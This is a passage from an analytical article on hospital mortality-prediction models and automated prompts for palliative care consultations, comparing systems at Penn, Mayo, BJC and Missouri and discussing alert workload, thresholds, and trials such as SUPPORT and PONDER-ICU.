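Advance care planning means discussing and recording what care a patient would want later. The published figures make the system look much less effective than it was. *Recognising dying*, a 2026 article, still repeats all three figures.

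The system prompted 77 of the 85 consultations, and doctors requested the other eight in the ordinary way. Consultations also came earlier, after a median of 1.2 days in hospital instead of 2.6. The consultation rate for patients below the threshold stayed at 4% to 5%, so the difference between the two periods is unlikely to be due to some other change, such as a general rise in enthusiasm for palliative care.

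Ward teams declined about 43% of the automatic consultations, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. Some felt they were already meeting the patient's needs, and others saw no palliative needs at that point. These reasons are sensible, given that mortality risk was a poor guide to palliative need in the Duke study. No patient or caregiver refused a consultation that the team had accepted.

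Resuscitation status changed for 30% of the high-risk patients before the system was introduced and 29% with it in use. Many more patients saw a palliative specialist without a visible rise in DNR orders, as one would hope with a prompt that only starts a review. However, the groups were small, so a true difference of about ten percentage points in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

A ward system like this would need changes to suit intensive care. Swedish ICU doctors made many of their decisions to limit treatment on the first day, so a prompt on the second day would come too late to inform those decisions.

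### Mayo Clinic's Control Tower

In *Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling*, Wilson, Philpot and colleagues (2021) describe a system built at Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, that relies on people at every step. They consider risk of death a poor measure of who needs palliative care, so their model scores each inpatient's need from 0 to 100 instead. But hospitals do not record need directly, so a model like this has to learn from a substitute, such as past consultations, which reflect doctors' referral habits.

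The score appears on a workstation called the Control Tower, next to laboratory values, other illnesses and recent hospital events. Patients with 7 points or more appear in red. That cut-off looks low, but it only decides who is eligible for the next steps:

1. On weekdays, an operator goes through the list and removes patients who are about to leave, are in hospice or already have a palliative care team.
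2. The operator emails the 12 highest-ranked patients to the palliative team, with their scores and the factors behind them. Mayo chose 12 to match the number the team could handle.
3. A palliative care clinician reviews each case and records whether they agree.
4. If they agree, the team approaches the attending doctor and suggests a referral.

The attending doctor therefore hears from a colleague who has already looked at the case, and can ask that colleague why.

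Mayo tested this with a stepped-wedge trial in 12 nursing units from cardiology, critical care and oncology. In a stepped-wedge trial, all units begin with usual care and switch to the new system in a random order, so each unit can be compared with itself before the switch and with units that have not yet switched. *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral* (2023) reports that, among 1,717 patients, the rate of palliative care consultations was 44% higher with the tool (95% confidence interval 11% to 92%).

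When planning the trial, Wilson and colleagues assumed that about 18% of eligible patients would have a consultation under usual care. If that was roughly right, a 44% increase would bring the share to about 26%, a much smaller change than at Penn.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two periods, but it has weaknesses. The analysis left out a third of the 2,544 randomised patients. The COVID-19 pandemic began partway through the trial, which ran from August 2019 to November 2020. In a stepped-wedge trial, most of the time with the tool comes late, so its effect is hard to separate from that of a sudden change in the hospital, even with a statistical adjustment for trends. Critical care was only one of the three specialties included, so the overall figure is not a reliable guide to the tool's effect in an ICU.

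Mayo has since rebuilt the system inside its electronic record with the company Bayesian Health. The palliative team sees a live list for the whole hospital, and bedside clinicians get separate guidance. Healthcare Innovation's *Mayo Clinic, Bayesian Health Develop Solution to Expand Palliative Care Access* credits the earlier trial with cutting readmissions by 25% within 60 days and 28% within 90 days, and with improving quality of life. The researchers reported odds ratios of 0.75 and 0.72, from an analysis they called exploratory. An odds ratio of 0.75 means a 25% cut only when the event is rare. If 30% of patients would otherwise have been readmitted, it means about 24% were, a cut of roughly a fifth. According to the protocol, the researchers chose not to measure quality of life because hospital records do not routinely contain it.

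### Alerts and messages to the treating doctor

The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) uses risk categories instead of percentages. According to CAPC's summary, UPMC's algorithms sort inpatients by their risk of dying within 90 days and automatically alert clinicians to anyone at intermediate or high risk. The alert is meant to prompt a conversation about the goals of care, a palliative care consultation or both. Categories avoid the false precision of a figure like 70%, but they also group very different patients together. Including the intermediate group makes sense if the alert is used to start conversations, which can help even someone who will live for years, but much less sense if doctors take it to mean that the patient will soon die. CAPC reports no results, so its description does not show whether such alerts work.

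BJC HealthCare, based in St. Louis, used person-to-person messages to alert doctors to high-risk patients. Saleska, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Improving End-of-Life Care through AI-Based Clinical Decision Support*, describe a programme in eight of its hospitals that combined a mortality model with extra palliative care staff and training for more than 300 clinicians. A designated staff member at each hospital organised the messages, and doctors answered 93% of them. For patients with no earlier goals-of-care discussion on record, 54% of the doctors who replied chose to hold one themselves and another 24% asked the palliative team to do it.

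Between 2021 and 2024, recorded goals-of-care discussions rose from 1.2% to 6.7% of all hospital stays, and palliative care consultations from 2.2% to 3.6%. Most of the growth was in conversations that ward doctors could hold themselves. The figures have no comparison group, and the first hospitals started the programme in December 2020, so the 2021 figures already include some of its effect.

A rise in recorded conversations can also partly reflect better record-keeping. *Machine Learning for Targeted ACP in Cancer Patients* (2024) describes a Duke University project for cancer inpatients in which the share of patients with a documented care-planning talk rose from 2.3% to 80.5%. Resuscitation status, hospice referrals and deaths did not change. Doctors may already have been holding some of these talks without writing them down.

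Doctors may agree that a patient is at risk of dying and still not plan a conversation about care. *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions* reports a small Indiana hospital pilot that excluded patients who went directly to intensive care. Researchers calculated the risk of death and messaged it to the ward doctor on the second day. The doctors agreed that all 42 patients were at risk, but planned a goals-of-care discussion or palliative care consultation for only nine, compared with four of 42 in an earlier group. The paper gives this difference a p-value below 0.001, which cannot be right for such small numbers. A standard test gives about 0.13, so chance could easily explain the difference.

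### The Missouri system that started in intensive care

The system at University of Missouri Health Care is the clearest case of a mortality model prompting doctors in an ICU, and it failed. *A Machine Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support System to Improve End-of-Life Care* describes how the hospital introduced the system in its medical ICU and then extended it to the whole hospital. The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different random sample of patients. It produced a "PRISM score" for the short-term risk of dying, meaning within a year at most. A score above 50% set off an alert.

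For 16 weeks before the new system was introduced and 43 weeks after, the researchers tracked palliative care consultations, DNR orders and the documentation of advance directives, in which patients state their wishes for future care. They used an interrupted time series, a method that projects the earlier trend forward and tests whether the rate jumps or changes direction when the system starts. They also compared patients above the alert threshold with those below it, because a change that affected the whole hospital would show up in both groups.

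Neither consultations nor DNR orders increased. Documentation of advance directives improved immediately, but it had been falling steeply, and a rate that has just dropped often recovers on its own. The model also ranked patients substantially less well than it had in development. The hospital withdrew the model after 16 months.

The researchers name three possible causes: poor model performance, the design of the alert system, and "system-level factors", meaning conditions in the hospital.

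The model's performance is the best documented of these. Discrimination can drop because the live data feed may lack items that were in the training records. It can also drop because patients and treatments change, and the Missouri paper cites research on how the COVID-19 pandemic made mortality models less accurate. The choice of unit could matter too. A model trained on all admissions can score well by separating very sick patients from the many who are hardly sick, but nearly everyone in an ICU is very sick, so their risks are harder to tell apart.

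The model's inaccuracy cannot explain the result by itself. If doctors had acted on the alerts, consultations would have risen among the flagged patients, however badly the model had chosen them. Doctors must have dismissed most of the alerts, or agreed with them and done nothing more. Poor accuracy may well have led them to do this, since a doctor who gets several alerts about patients who are plainly recovering will soon stop reading them. In that case, the alerts still failed because of how doctors responded, and a more accurate model would have helped only if they had noticed the improvement.

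The design of the alert is therefore a plausible explanation. An on-screen message arrives while the doctor is doing something else and leaves the doctor to do the rest, from checking the case to raising the subject with the family. At Mayo the palliative team did part of this work beforehand, and at Penn the consultation was the starting point. The Indiana doctors' response shows that a prediction may lead to little action even when everybody accepts it.

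System-level factors could include a shortage of palliative specialists, or ICU doctors who believe that they already provide this care. A study without any mortality model suggests that such factors can be enough. Frugoli, Bas and colleagues, in *Icups*, report on an ICU at Community Memorial Health System that introduced five fixed triggers:

- the most severe class of heart failure
- stage 4 cancer
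- failure of more than three organ systems
- advanced dementia
- more than seven days in the ICU

The hospital also created a new set of consultation orders and sent a member of the palliative team to the daily ICU rounds. The share of patients who had a consultation was 28.8% of 177 before the change and 26.8% of 239 afterwards. Neither a faulty model nor an absent palliative team explains why consultations did not increase. However, the unit already had a high rate before the change, roughly ten times that of the Düsseldorf surgical ICUs, so most patients who needed a consultation may already have been getting one.

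Missouri introduced the model, the alert and the working arrangements together, so readers cannot tell from its consultation rates which of the three was at fault. A record of what doctors did with each alert would help identify the problem. If doctors mostly dismissed alerts for patients who went on to recover, the model was probably to blame. If they quickly dismissed alerts for every kind of patient, that would suggest the alert was badly designed. If they agreed to many consultations that were never carried out, that would mean there were too few specialists.

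The Missouri researchers counted a rise in DNR orders as an improvement. That is reasonable if the orders reflect what patients want, but a count of orders cannot show whether they do. Because the model ranked patients poorly, following its alerts might have led doctors to discuss limits on treatment with the wrong people, so their indifference to the alerts may have prevented some harm.

### Which designs went with more consultations

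| System | Setting | How the prompt reached the treating team | Change in consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palliative Connect | Wards | Automatic consultation that the team could decline | 16% to 63% of high-risk admissions |
| Mayo Control Tower | Cardiology, oncology and critical care | Suggestion from a palliative clinician | Rate 44% higher |
| BJC HealthCare | Eight hospitals | Message organised by a member of staff | 2.2% to 3.6% of all stays |
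| Missouri | Medical ICU, then whole hospital | Computer alert | No increase |
| Community Memorial | ICU | Fixed triggers and palliative staff on rounds | 28.8% to 26.8% of ICU patients |

Consultations rose where the hospital made them automatic or had a person deliver the prompt, but not where it relied on a computer alert alone. The sizes of the changes are not comparable, because Penn counted only high-risk patients and BJC counted everyone in hospital. BJC's increase might have looked far larger if it had reported only its flagged patients.

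The setting is a bigger obstacle. The two systems with separate experience in intensive care, Missouri and Community Memorial, are also the two that saw no increase. Their designs may have been weak, or ICUs may be harder to change than wards because their doctors already talk to families about dying and see less reason to call someone else. Community Memorial saw no increase even with a palliative clinician on its rounds, which suggests that personal contact is not always enough.

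Only Mayo ran a randomised trial, and it compared the whole system with usual care, so it does not show how much of the increase came from the model and how much from a palliative team contacting doctors every weekday. A team that chose its 12 patients with a simple checklist might have achieved the same increase. To test this, a hospital would have to keep the operator, the email and the phone calls the same in both groups and randomise only the method of choosing patients.

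The evidence for automatic orders is better, because a separate trial tested the default itself. Consultations rose from 16.6% to 43.9%, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Study Describes Benefits of Ordering Palliative Care in EHR by Default* (2024).

Penn's follow-up to Palliative Connect replaces the automatic consultation with an alert. The PAIR Center's *A Pragmatic Clinical Trial To Improve Inpatient Palliative Care Delivery* lists the randomised trial as in progress. According to the trial record on Syfrah, the alert appears at 8 a.m. on the second full day in hospital. It states that the patient is likely to benefit from palliative care and requires doctors to choose whether to provide it themselves, call a specialist or defer.

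Another trial recorded on Syfrah tests two ways of prompting. In one group, the computer orders a specialist consultation by default for every patient with a one-year risk of death of at least 60%. In the other, only the highest-risk patients get the default order. For patients at moderately high risk, ward doctors with palliative care training receive an alert to document whether they have dealt with the patient's palliative needs. The groups differ in training as well as in the type of prompt, so a difference in results could not be attributed to the prompt alone.

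## How much work the prompts create

A palliative care team can see only so many new patients a week, and each prompt takes staff time even when it doesn't lead to a consultation. The number of prompts depends heavily on the risk threshold. A hospital can estimate that number before switching a system on, using the model's sensitivity and specificity and how many of its patients die.

### How a threshold sets the workload

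A hypothetical ICU admits 1,000 patients a year, of whom 150 die. The hospital's palliative care team can take four new ICU patients a week, or 208 a year. The hospital is choosing between two thresholds for its mortality model.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 85% |
| Specificity | 90% | 70% |
| Prompts for patients who die | 90 | about 128 |
| Prompts for patients who survive | 85 | 255 |
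| Total prompts | 175 | about 383 |
| Share of prompts for patients who die | 51% | 33% |

Of the additional prompts at the lower threshold, about 38 (18%) are for patients who die and 170 are for patients who survive. Survivors outnumber deaths by nearly six to one in this unit, so even a modest fall in specificity produces many more prompts.

The lower threshold would also create more prompts than the team could handle, 383 for 208 places. If the team took patients in order of arrival, it would see about 69 of those who die. At the higher threshold, it could see all 90 of the prompted patients who die and would do fewer consultations.

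The higher threshold produces an average of 3.4 prompts a week, but if they arrive at random, about one week in four will have five or more. The team must also find time for patients whom doctors refer without a prompt. In the Chicago study, half of all consultations were for patients who met no trigger.

### Survivors, repeats and patients the team already knows

A prompt can be useful even if the patient survives. Keller was breathless and agitated, and her daughter had misunderstood the dialysis, so the consultation would have been worthwhile even if Keller had later gone home. Some survivors are also close to the end of their lives. Sara and Walker report that one in five ICU survivors dies within a year of discharge, which would be 170 of the 850 survivors in the invented unit. A prompt for a patient who dies may add nothing if the palliative team is already visiting or the family has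 already made its decisions.

Daily scoring increases the number of prompts in two ways. If the system sends a new prompt every day a patient stays above the threshold, Keller's doctor could receive five in a week about the same consultation. Each survivor also has several chances to cross the threshold. If 10% of survivors crossed it on any given day, and each day's score were independent of the others, 41% would cross it at least once in five days. The true figure would be lower, because a patient's scores are more stable from one day to the next. A hospital that measures specificity only on admission will still underestimate the number of prompts from a model that runs every day.

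Hospitals can remove much of this excess by counting patients instead of alerts, pausing the prompts after a review and excluding anyone the palliative team already knows.

### Measured workloads

The best-known estimate for intensive care comes from Hua and colleagues' *Estimates of the need for palliative care consultation across United States ICUs* (2014), which applied several sets of fixed triggers to about 385,000 admissions between 2001 and 2008. One set flagged 13.8% of admissions, and several sets combined flagged 19.7%. The first figure varied little between units, with the middle half between 10.2% and 16.5%. At these rates, an ICU with 1,000 admissions a year would have roughly 140 to 200 patients to refer, which would fill most of the invented team's places.

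A recent pilot in Mayo Clinic's medical ICU in Florida produced a much smaller workload. The system excluded patients already under palliative care, and its score for palliative need flagged 52 others between August 2024 and January 2025, about two a week. A palliative specialist considered 46 of them suitable, but the ICU doctors agreed to a consultation for 17. They gave no reason for 16 of the 29 refusals. In five others the patient was about to leave the ICU, and in three the ICU team was already having palliative care conversations itself.

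Mayo also tried a similar model in its primary care practice in Minnesota from July 2020 to May 2021. Each week a palliative specialist reviewed the records of the 40 patients with the highest scores. If the specialist agreed that a consultation was appropriate, and the patient's clinic had been randomly assigned to the new system by then, the specialist messaged the primary care doctor.

| Stage of the primary care pilot | Number |
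|---|---|
| Patients potentially eligible | 127,080 |
| Presentations for specialist review | 1,592 (934 patients) |
| Patients whose doctor received a prompt | 142 |
| Consultations ordered | 72 |
| Consultations completed during the pilot | 37 |

The drop from 1,592 to 142 is partly due to the study design, because specialists also reviewed patients whose doctors would receive no prompt. But the specialists accepted only 18% of the cases they reviewed. They postponed the decision by a week or 90 days for two-thirds of the patients, for example because the patient was in hospital or already had good symptom control. Some patients came up for review as many as seven times. Many of the rejected cases were therefore badly timed, and the model had not necessarily picked the wrong people.

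Mui, Holdsworth and colleagues (2026), in *Building a presence*, interviewed 34 staff at six Californian health systems over two years. Three of the systems used algorithms to find patients for outpatient or community palliative services. The algorithms supplied patients more steadily than referrals alone, but they also flagged many people whom staff found unsuitable after reading their records, or who declined the service. Staff still had to persuade the treating doctors, and one programme struggled to get doctors to review its lists.

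Eight programme leaders on a panel run by CAPC reported earlier referrals with no increase in total consultations, because the palliative team can set the threshold to suit its capacity and treating doctors handle many of the conversations themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the published increases in consultations at Penn, Mayo and BJC, which all had leaders on the panel. The leaders may have meant that their teams' overall workload stayed manageable, but a hospital planning its staffing should expect more consultations if the prompts work.

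### How many specialists there are

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) and several other medical boards run the US certification exam in hospice and palliative medicine. According to ABIM's *HPM Diplomate Report 2026* (2026), 9,839 physicians have passed it, including some who have since retired or let their certificates lapse. About five-eighths of them are ABIM's own members, and 4,885 of those members hold a valid certificate, 5.4% more than a year earlier.

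*Severe shortage of palliative care clinicians looms, researchers say*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes an older projection that the number of certified physicians would fall from 7,618 in 2019 to 6,660 in 2033. ABIM's count is still rising, but it isn't directly comparable because it covers only some of the physicians in that projection.

CAPC's *Key Findings*, from August 2024, counts 19,920 American clinicians of all disciplines with a specialist certificate in palliative care. They include 2.86 prescribers (physicians, advanced practice nurses and physician associates) per 100,000 people. Only 34.5% of rural hospitals have a palliative care service, compared with 83.6% of all hospitals with at least 50 beds, so a prompt to call a specialist would be useless at many rural hospitals.

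Britain has even fewer specialist doctors. Paes and Kite (2026), in *The state of UK palliative care*, estimate that 791 consultants were in post in 2024, equivalent to 569 working full time. That is about 0.85 per 100,000 people, whereas Australia and Ireland recommend two. About 40% of British hospitals lack a seven-day specialist service, so a patient whom a model flags on Friday evening may wait until Monday, and many ICU patients die or leave the unit sooner than that.

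Existing teams are already busier. In CAPC's *The results are in* (2025), 76.4% of the 144 American team leaders whose teams had stayed the same size reported more consultations. Staffing may affect how many patients a team sees more than automatic screening does. In 2018, according to CAPC's *Latest Trends and Insights in Hospital Palliative Care 2019* (2019), teams saw an average of 6.2% of admissions in hospitals with automatic screening criteria and 5.1% in those without. The gap was much wider between hospitals with at least three full-time palliative staff per 10,000 admissions (7.6%) and those with fewer than 1.5 (3.9%). Hospitals with more demand may hire more staff, so this comparison does not prove that staffing caused the difference.

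### Choosing a threshold by capacity and benefit

A hospital could lower its threshold until the palliative care team has no time for more prompts, but the last few may not be worthwhile. Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, suggest putting a value on each possible result of a prompt. They simulated a system for the general medical wards of Stanford Hospital, in which a model of 12-month mortality would prompt doctors to offer advance care planning. They used healthcare spending as a convenient measure of benefit, taking most of the figures from a trial of palliative consultations in 2002 and 2003 and adjusting them for inflation.

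| Average cost per patient | Planning appropriate | Planning not appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning provided | $28,613 | $14,970 |
| Planning not provided | $37,085 | $11,646 |

Providing planning to a suitable patient saves $8,472, and providing it to an unsuitable one costs $3,324. A prompt is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the patient is suitable exceeds 3,324 ÷ (3,324 + 8,472), or about 28%.

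This calculation can be applied to the invented ICU by treating the patients who die as the suitable ones. Lowering the threshold would lose the hospital money because only 18% of the additional prompts are for patients who die, even though the figure for all prompts at the lower threshold, 33%, looks good enough. A hospital should therefore judge a lower threshold by the prompts it adds. The dollar values are much less reliable than the method because, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge, healthcare spending does not capture a family's understanding or a patient's relief from pain.

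The researchers then simulated 5,000 days, averaging 9.4 admissions a day, to see how practical limits reduce the benefit. A palliative care nurse had reviewed the records of the 178 patients in the simulation and considered 29% suitable. In the best case, every suitable patient the model flagged received planning.

| Limits in the simulation | Share of best-case benefit |
|---|---|
| One patient a day | just under 50% |
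| Planning takes two days on average | about 75% |
| Planning takes four days on average | 62.5% |
| Three patients a day, two days on average, 10% of patients ruled out for non-clinical reasons | about 65% |
| The same, with outpatient follow-up for half of the missed patients | 76% |

57% of hospital stays lasted three days or less, so many patients went home before staff could finish their work. Each increase in daily capacity helped less than the last, because few days had four or more suitable patients. At every starting capacity, outpatient follow-up that reached half of the missed patients did more good than adding capacity for one more inpatient a day.

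The simulation probably understates the effect of limited capacity. It applied the daily limit only to suitable patients, although conversations with unsuitable patients also take time. And in intensive care, outpatient follow-up can help only patients who survive.

#### Patients whom a prompt would actually help

In *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, Taseen and Ethier (2021) fixed the workload in advance by setting each model's risk threshold to flag 10% of admissions. They tested four models of one-year mortality on 22,034 past admissions to two hospital sites in Sherbrooke, Quebec, where this rule would have produced about six alerts a day.

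The purpose of the alerts was to get doctors to discuss and record a patient's wishes about resuscitation in a code status order. Doctors had already done this in 69% of the admissions of patients who died within a year. Taseen and Ethier therefore calculated how many alerts it would take to reach one more such patient:

number needed to benefit = all alerts ÷ alerts for patients who died within a year and had no order

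The best model required 5.4 alerts for each additional patient, and the other three required between 8.4 and 10.9. The best model would have produced 2,204 alerts in a year, 63% of them (about 1,390) for patients who died within a year. But nearly 1,000 of those patients' admissions already had an order, so an alert could have added one in only about 400.

Results differed even more between the two sites than between the models. The simplest model had an AUC of 0.77 at both sites. At one, it took about nine alerts to find a dying patient without an order. At the other, doctors recorded orders far more consistently, and only four of 456 alerts would have found such a patient. No measure of the model's accuracy would have revealed this difference, so a hospital should check how consistently its doctors already record orders before it buys a model.

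Taseen and Ethier also weighed the benefits against the time that unnecessary conversations take. They based the weighting on doctors' past behaviour. Doctors had recorded about 1.9 orders for patients who lived longer than a year for every order for a patient who died within a year, as if they considered missing a dying patient 1.9 times as bad as having an unnecessary conversation. With this weighting, only two of the four models improved on usual care. The ratio may be too low, because doctors who are short of time may have fewer conversations than they think their patients need.

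The number needed to benefit may be too low because it assumes that doctors act on every alert. If they acted on half, the best model would need almost 11 alerts for each additional patient. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of acting earlier, which could make the number too high. An order written on the last day of a stay counted as usual care, even though an alert might have led to the same conversation a week earlier and could have left time to plan treatment rather than react to a crisis.

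In the Sherbrooke data, among patients with an order, most preferred not to have CPR once their predicted risk of death exceeded 10% to 15%. A threshold that low would probably suit patients, but it would flag more than half of all admissions for staff to review.

### When there are more prompts than places

A team with more prompts than it can handle can rank patients and see those with the highest scores. In the invented ICU, if the team filled its 208 places this way, it would see roughly 96 of the patients who die, compared with 69 if it saw patients in order of arrival. But ranking means the hospital no longer has a fixed threshold, and it favours the patients most likely to die, some of whom will have too little time left to benefit.

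A person can screen the prompts first to remove duplicates, badly timed prompts and those for patients who already have good care. But screening takes specialist time before anyone has seen a patient. If we assume ten minutes per review, the 40 weekly reviews in Mayo's primary care pilot would take nearly seven hours. Mayo's researchers suggested that a nurse coordinator could do much of this work. Screening also brings back the personal judgment that hospitals introduced the system partly to reduce, so someone needs to check a sample of the patients the screener rejects.

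ICU staff can also provide more of the basic palliative care and leave complex cases to specialists. This could reach far more people. CAPC says over 136,000 American clinicians have taken its courses in communication, symptom control and related skills. Golestani and Bollig point out that the approach assumes ICU staff have the time, training and institutional support, which is not true everywhere. It also needs a reliable way to recognise cases that need a specialist, but no trigger or questionnaire has a validated cut-off for this. Families lose an independent voice, because the doctor who discusses the goals of care with them also directs the treatment.

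### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when clinicians receive many alerts that require no action. It could start quickly, because a doctor whose first three prompts all concern patients who survive may not read the fourth. In the invented ICU, a doctor has about an 11% chance of starting with three such prompts at the higher threshold and a 30% chance at the lower one.

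There is little direct evidence on whether palliative care prompts cause alert fatigue. One leader on CAPC's panel, from the American health system MedStar Health, said without giving figures that senior doctors distrusted an early, unspecific alert and were more likely to ignore it. According to this account, MedStar then improved the algorithm and set a fairly high threshold. The Missouri alerts did not increase consultations, but nobody has shown that fatigue was the reason.

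Some doctors welcome prompts when they are rare and come from a colleague. Doctors at BJC answered nearly all of the messages that its staff organised. In Mayo's primary care pilot, 21 of the 28 doctors who answered a survey found the message at least moderately helpful, and one said it had revealed a need they had missed. But 64 of the 92 doctors surveyed did not respond, and those who ignored the messages were probably less likely to answer the survey.

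Doctors can have good reasons to decline a prompt, as Penn's ward teams often did, so a refusal alone doesn't show fatigue. To detect fatigue, a hospital would have to follow the same doctors as the number of prompts grows and check whether they answer fewer of them, or answer faster and without opening the patient's record.

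## What prompts change in treatment, family experience and survival

More consultations are useful only if they help patients or their families. Randomised trials have measured what treatment patients received, how their relatives felt afterwards and how many patients died. Most selected patients by diagnosis, age or time on a ventilator, without using a mortality model. They are therefore better evidence about the effects of a prompt than about whether a model identifies the right patients.

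### SUPPORT and computed prognoses

SUPPORT (the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments), reported in 1995, was the first large trial to give doctors computed prognoses. The study enrolled 9,105 seriously ill hospital patients with one of nine conditions, and a little over half of them took part in the trial. Doctors in the intervention group received estimates of their patients' chances of surviving the next six months, and trained nurses talked with patients and their families about the patients' wishes.

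*Rough set theory based prognostic classification models for hospice referral* describes the mortality model behind these estimates. The model combined ten physiological measurements with the patient's diagnosis, age, neurological function, any cancer and days already spent in hospital. SUPPORT excluded patients who died within 48 hours or went home within 72 hours.

According to *Improving hospital-based end of life care processes and outcomes*, a systematic review, SUPPORT found that the estimates and the nurses did not significantly improve pain, the use of hospital resources or the time before doctors wrote a DNR order. Patients and doctors also did not agree more often about withholding resuscitation.

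One likely reason is that doctors could read an estimate and carry on as before, as the doctors in the Indiana pilot usually did. A prognosis may have more influence once the patient knows it. A 1996 SUPPORT paper, quoted in *Design of, and enrollment in, the palliative care communication research initiative*, concluded that patients' understanding of their prognosis may strongly affect whether they choose life-extending treatment or comfort care.

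### Early consultation in intensive care

Palliative care consultation can change treatment considerably when it takes place. Ma, Chi and colleagues (*Early Palliative Care Consultation in the Medical ICU*, 2019) tested this in two units at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis. They randomly assigned one unit to early consultation and the other to usual care, then swapped the two after a break. Patients qualified if a palliative care screen, rather than a mortality model, identified them as being at high risk of complications or death. During early consultation periods, a specialist team saw them within 48 hours of ICU admission.

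| | Early consultation (97 patients) | Usual care (102 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a DNR or do-not-intubate order | 50.5% | 23.4% |
| Transferred to hospice | 18.6% | 4.9% |
| Had a tracheostomy | 1% | 7.8% |
| Median days on a ventilator | 4 | 6 |
| Median days in the ICU | 5 | 5.5 |
| Emergency visit or readmission after discharge | 17.3% | 38.9% |

All of these differences except the one in ICU stay were statistically significant. A tracheostomy is an opening in the neck that lets a patient stay on a ventilator for weeks, so a family that declines one has often decided against prolonged life support. The drop in readmissions is harder to interpret because patients in hospice seldom return to hospital.

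The share of patients with a limit on resuscitation more than doubled, whereas Palliative Connect had left it unchanged on the wards at Penn. A hospital that brings specialists into its ICU early should expect more limits on treatment, even if it intends the prompt only to start a review. The trial's results don't show how many of these limits matched what the patients wanted.

The trial was also small and took place at a single hospital. CU Anschutz's commentary on it, *Early Palliative Care Consultation in the Medical ICU*, points out that the palliative team had too few staff to include every eligible patient, which may have biased the comparison. The 2026 review *Conflict in intensive care units* lists a second randomised trial of early palliative care, with 91 ICU patients, in which families were more satisfied. The review also warns that screening can increase consultations without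 changing what happens afterwards.

### Default orders on the wards

The largest trial of automatic consultations, reported in *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024), enrolled 34,239 patients from across 11 whole American hospitals between 2016 and 2018. All were at least 65 and had advanced chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, dementia or kidney failure. The computer applied these fixed criteria without a mortality model. The trial had a stepped-wedge design, like Mayo's.

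The main analysis covered the 24,065 patients who stayed for at least 72 hours. Default orders raised the share of patients who had a consultation from 16.6% to 43.9% and brought consultations forward by about a day. More than half of the patients with a default order still did not see a specialist. Doctors cancelled fewer than 10% of the orders, according to HealthDay's *'Default' Orders for Palliative Care Speed Relief for Hospital Patients in Pain*, so they were not the main obstacle. Penn Medicine suggests staff shortages as one explanation, and the trial did not require hospitals to hire anyone.

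The orders did not significantly shorten hospital stays. The median stay was 0.5% shorter with them (95% confidence interval, 3.5% shorter to 2.5% longer). Penn Medicine also reports a planned secondary analysis, which estimated that consultation shortened stays by 9.6% among patients who had one only because of the default order. That estimate depends heavily on the statistical method. The orders added consultations for about 27% of patients, and if those patients account for the whole 0.5% difference, their stays were only about 2% shorter.

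With default orders, patients had 40% higher odds of having a DNR order at discharge and 30% higher odds of going to hospice.

A more recent trial used an algorithm to choose the patients. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, tested default orders for palliative care consultations in 562 outpatients with advanced cancer. Consultations rose from 8% to 44%, and the share of patients who received cancer drugs near the end of life fell from 16% to 6%. Outpatients can usually speak for themselves and have time to reconsider, so these results may not apply to sedated patients on ventilators.

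### PONDER-ICU

PONDER-ICU, the main recent trial in intensive care, prompted ICU doctors to think about prognosis and comfort care but did not send a specialist. *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* (Courtright, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on 3,500 hospital stays in 17 ICUs at 10 hospitals between February 2018 and October 2020. The patients had a chronic serious illness and had spent at least 48 hours on a ventilator.

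The researchers tested two nudges in the electronic record. In one, they asked doctors to document how well they expected the patient to be functioning in six months. In the other, they asked whether doctors had offered the family a comfort-focused alternative to current treatment and, if not, why not. After a period of usual care, some units used one nudge, some used the other and some used both. The doctors made the forecasts themselves, without a mortality model.

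Doctors completed the documents for 75% of patients. Neither nudge changed the length of stay or hospital mortality, alone or in combination. The question about comfort care did have some effect:

| | Usual care | Comfort-care question | Both nudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharged to hospice | 7.3% | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| Adjusted difference from usual care | | 6 points (1 to 10) | 6 points (0 to 12) |

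Doctors who received only the comfort-care question also wrote comfort-care orders earlier, after 3.6 days instead of 4.5. For a patient who is certain to die, this means almost a day less on machines, but if the outlook is still unclear, it also leaves less time to see whether treatment is working.

These findings need caution because the researchers compared three intervention groups with usual care on 22 secondary measures, making 66 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about three significant differences, and the trial reported three. But all three concerned hospice or comfort care and appeared only in groups whose doctors had to answer the comfort-care question, so chance is probably not the whole explanation.

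Writing down a prognosis had no measurable effect by itself, which fits the SUPPORT results. Doctors seem to change what they do when they are prompted about a particular option, and much less when a prompt only highlights a prediction. The wording of a prompt can therefore affect treatment even if no model is involved. If a hospital adds "consider comfort care" to a mortality alert, the alert can influence doctors' decisions as well as inform them.

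#### Why the trial counted death as a very long stay

PONDER-ICU measured success by length of stay, but it assigned every patient who died a stay at the 99th percentile. The default-order trial similarly counted deaths as the longest stays. Without this rule, an intervention could appear to succeed because patients died sooner.

For example, suppose three of five patients go home after 4, 6 and 15 days, and the other two die after 12 and 20 days. The median stay is 12 days. If doctors withdraw treatment from one of the dying patients on day 5 instead of day 12, and the patient dies that day, the median falls to 6 days, although nobody has gone home sooner. If each death counts as a 60-day stay, the median is 15 days in both cases.

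The rule prevents earlier deaths from looking like an improvement, but it doesn't count them as a harm, because someone who dies on day 5 receives the same value as someone who dies on day 20. It also doesn't capture the benefit to a dying patient who wanted to stop treatment and was spared two more weeks of it. A patient who leaves for hospice counts as having gone home, even if they die two days later, so more hospice transfers can shorten the measured stay.

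Ranking death as worse than any hospital stay is also a value judgment that some patients would reject. The results were similar when the researchers counted deaths as very short stays, at the 5th percentile, and when they did not rank deaths at all.

### What families experienced

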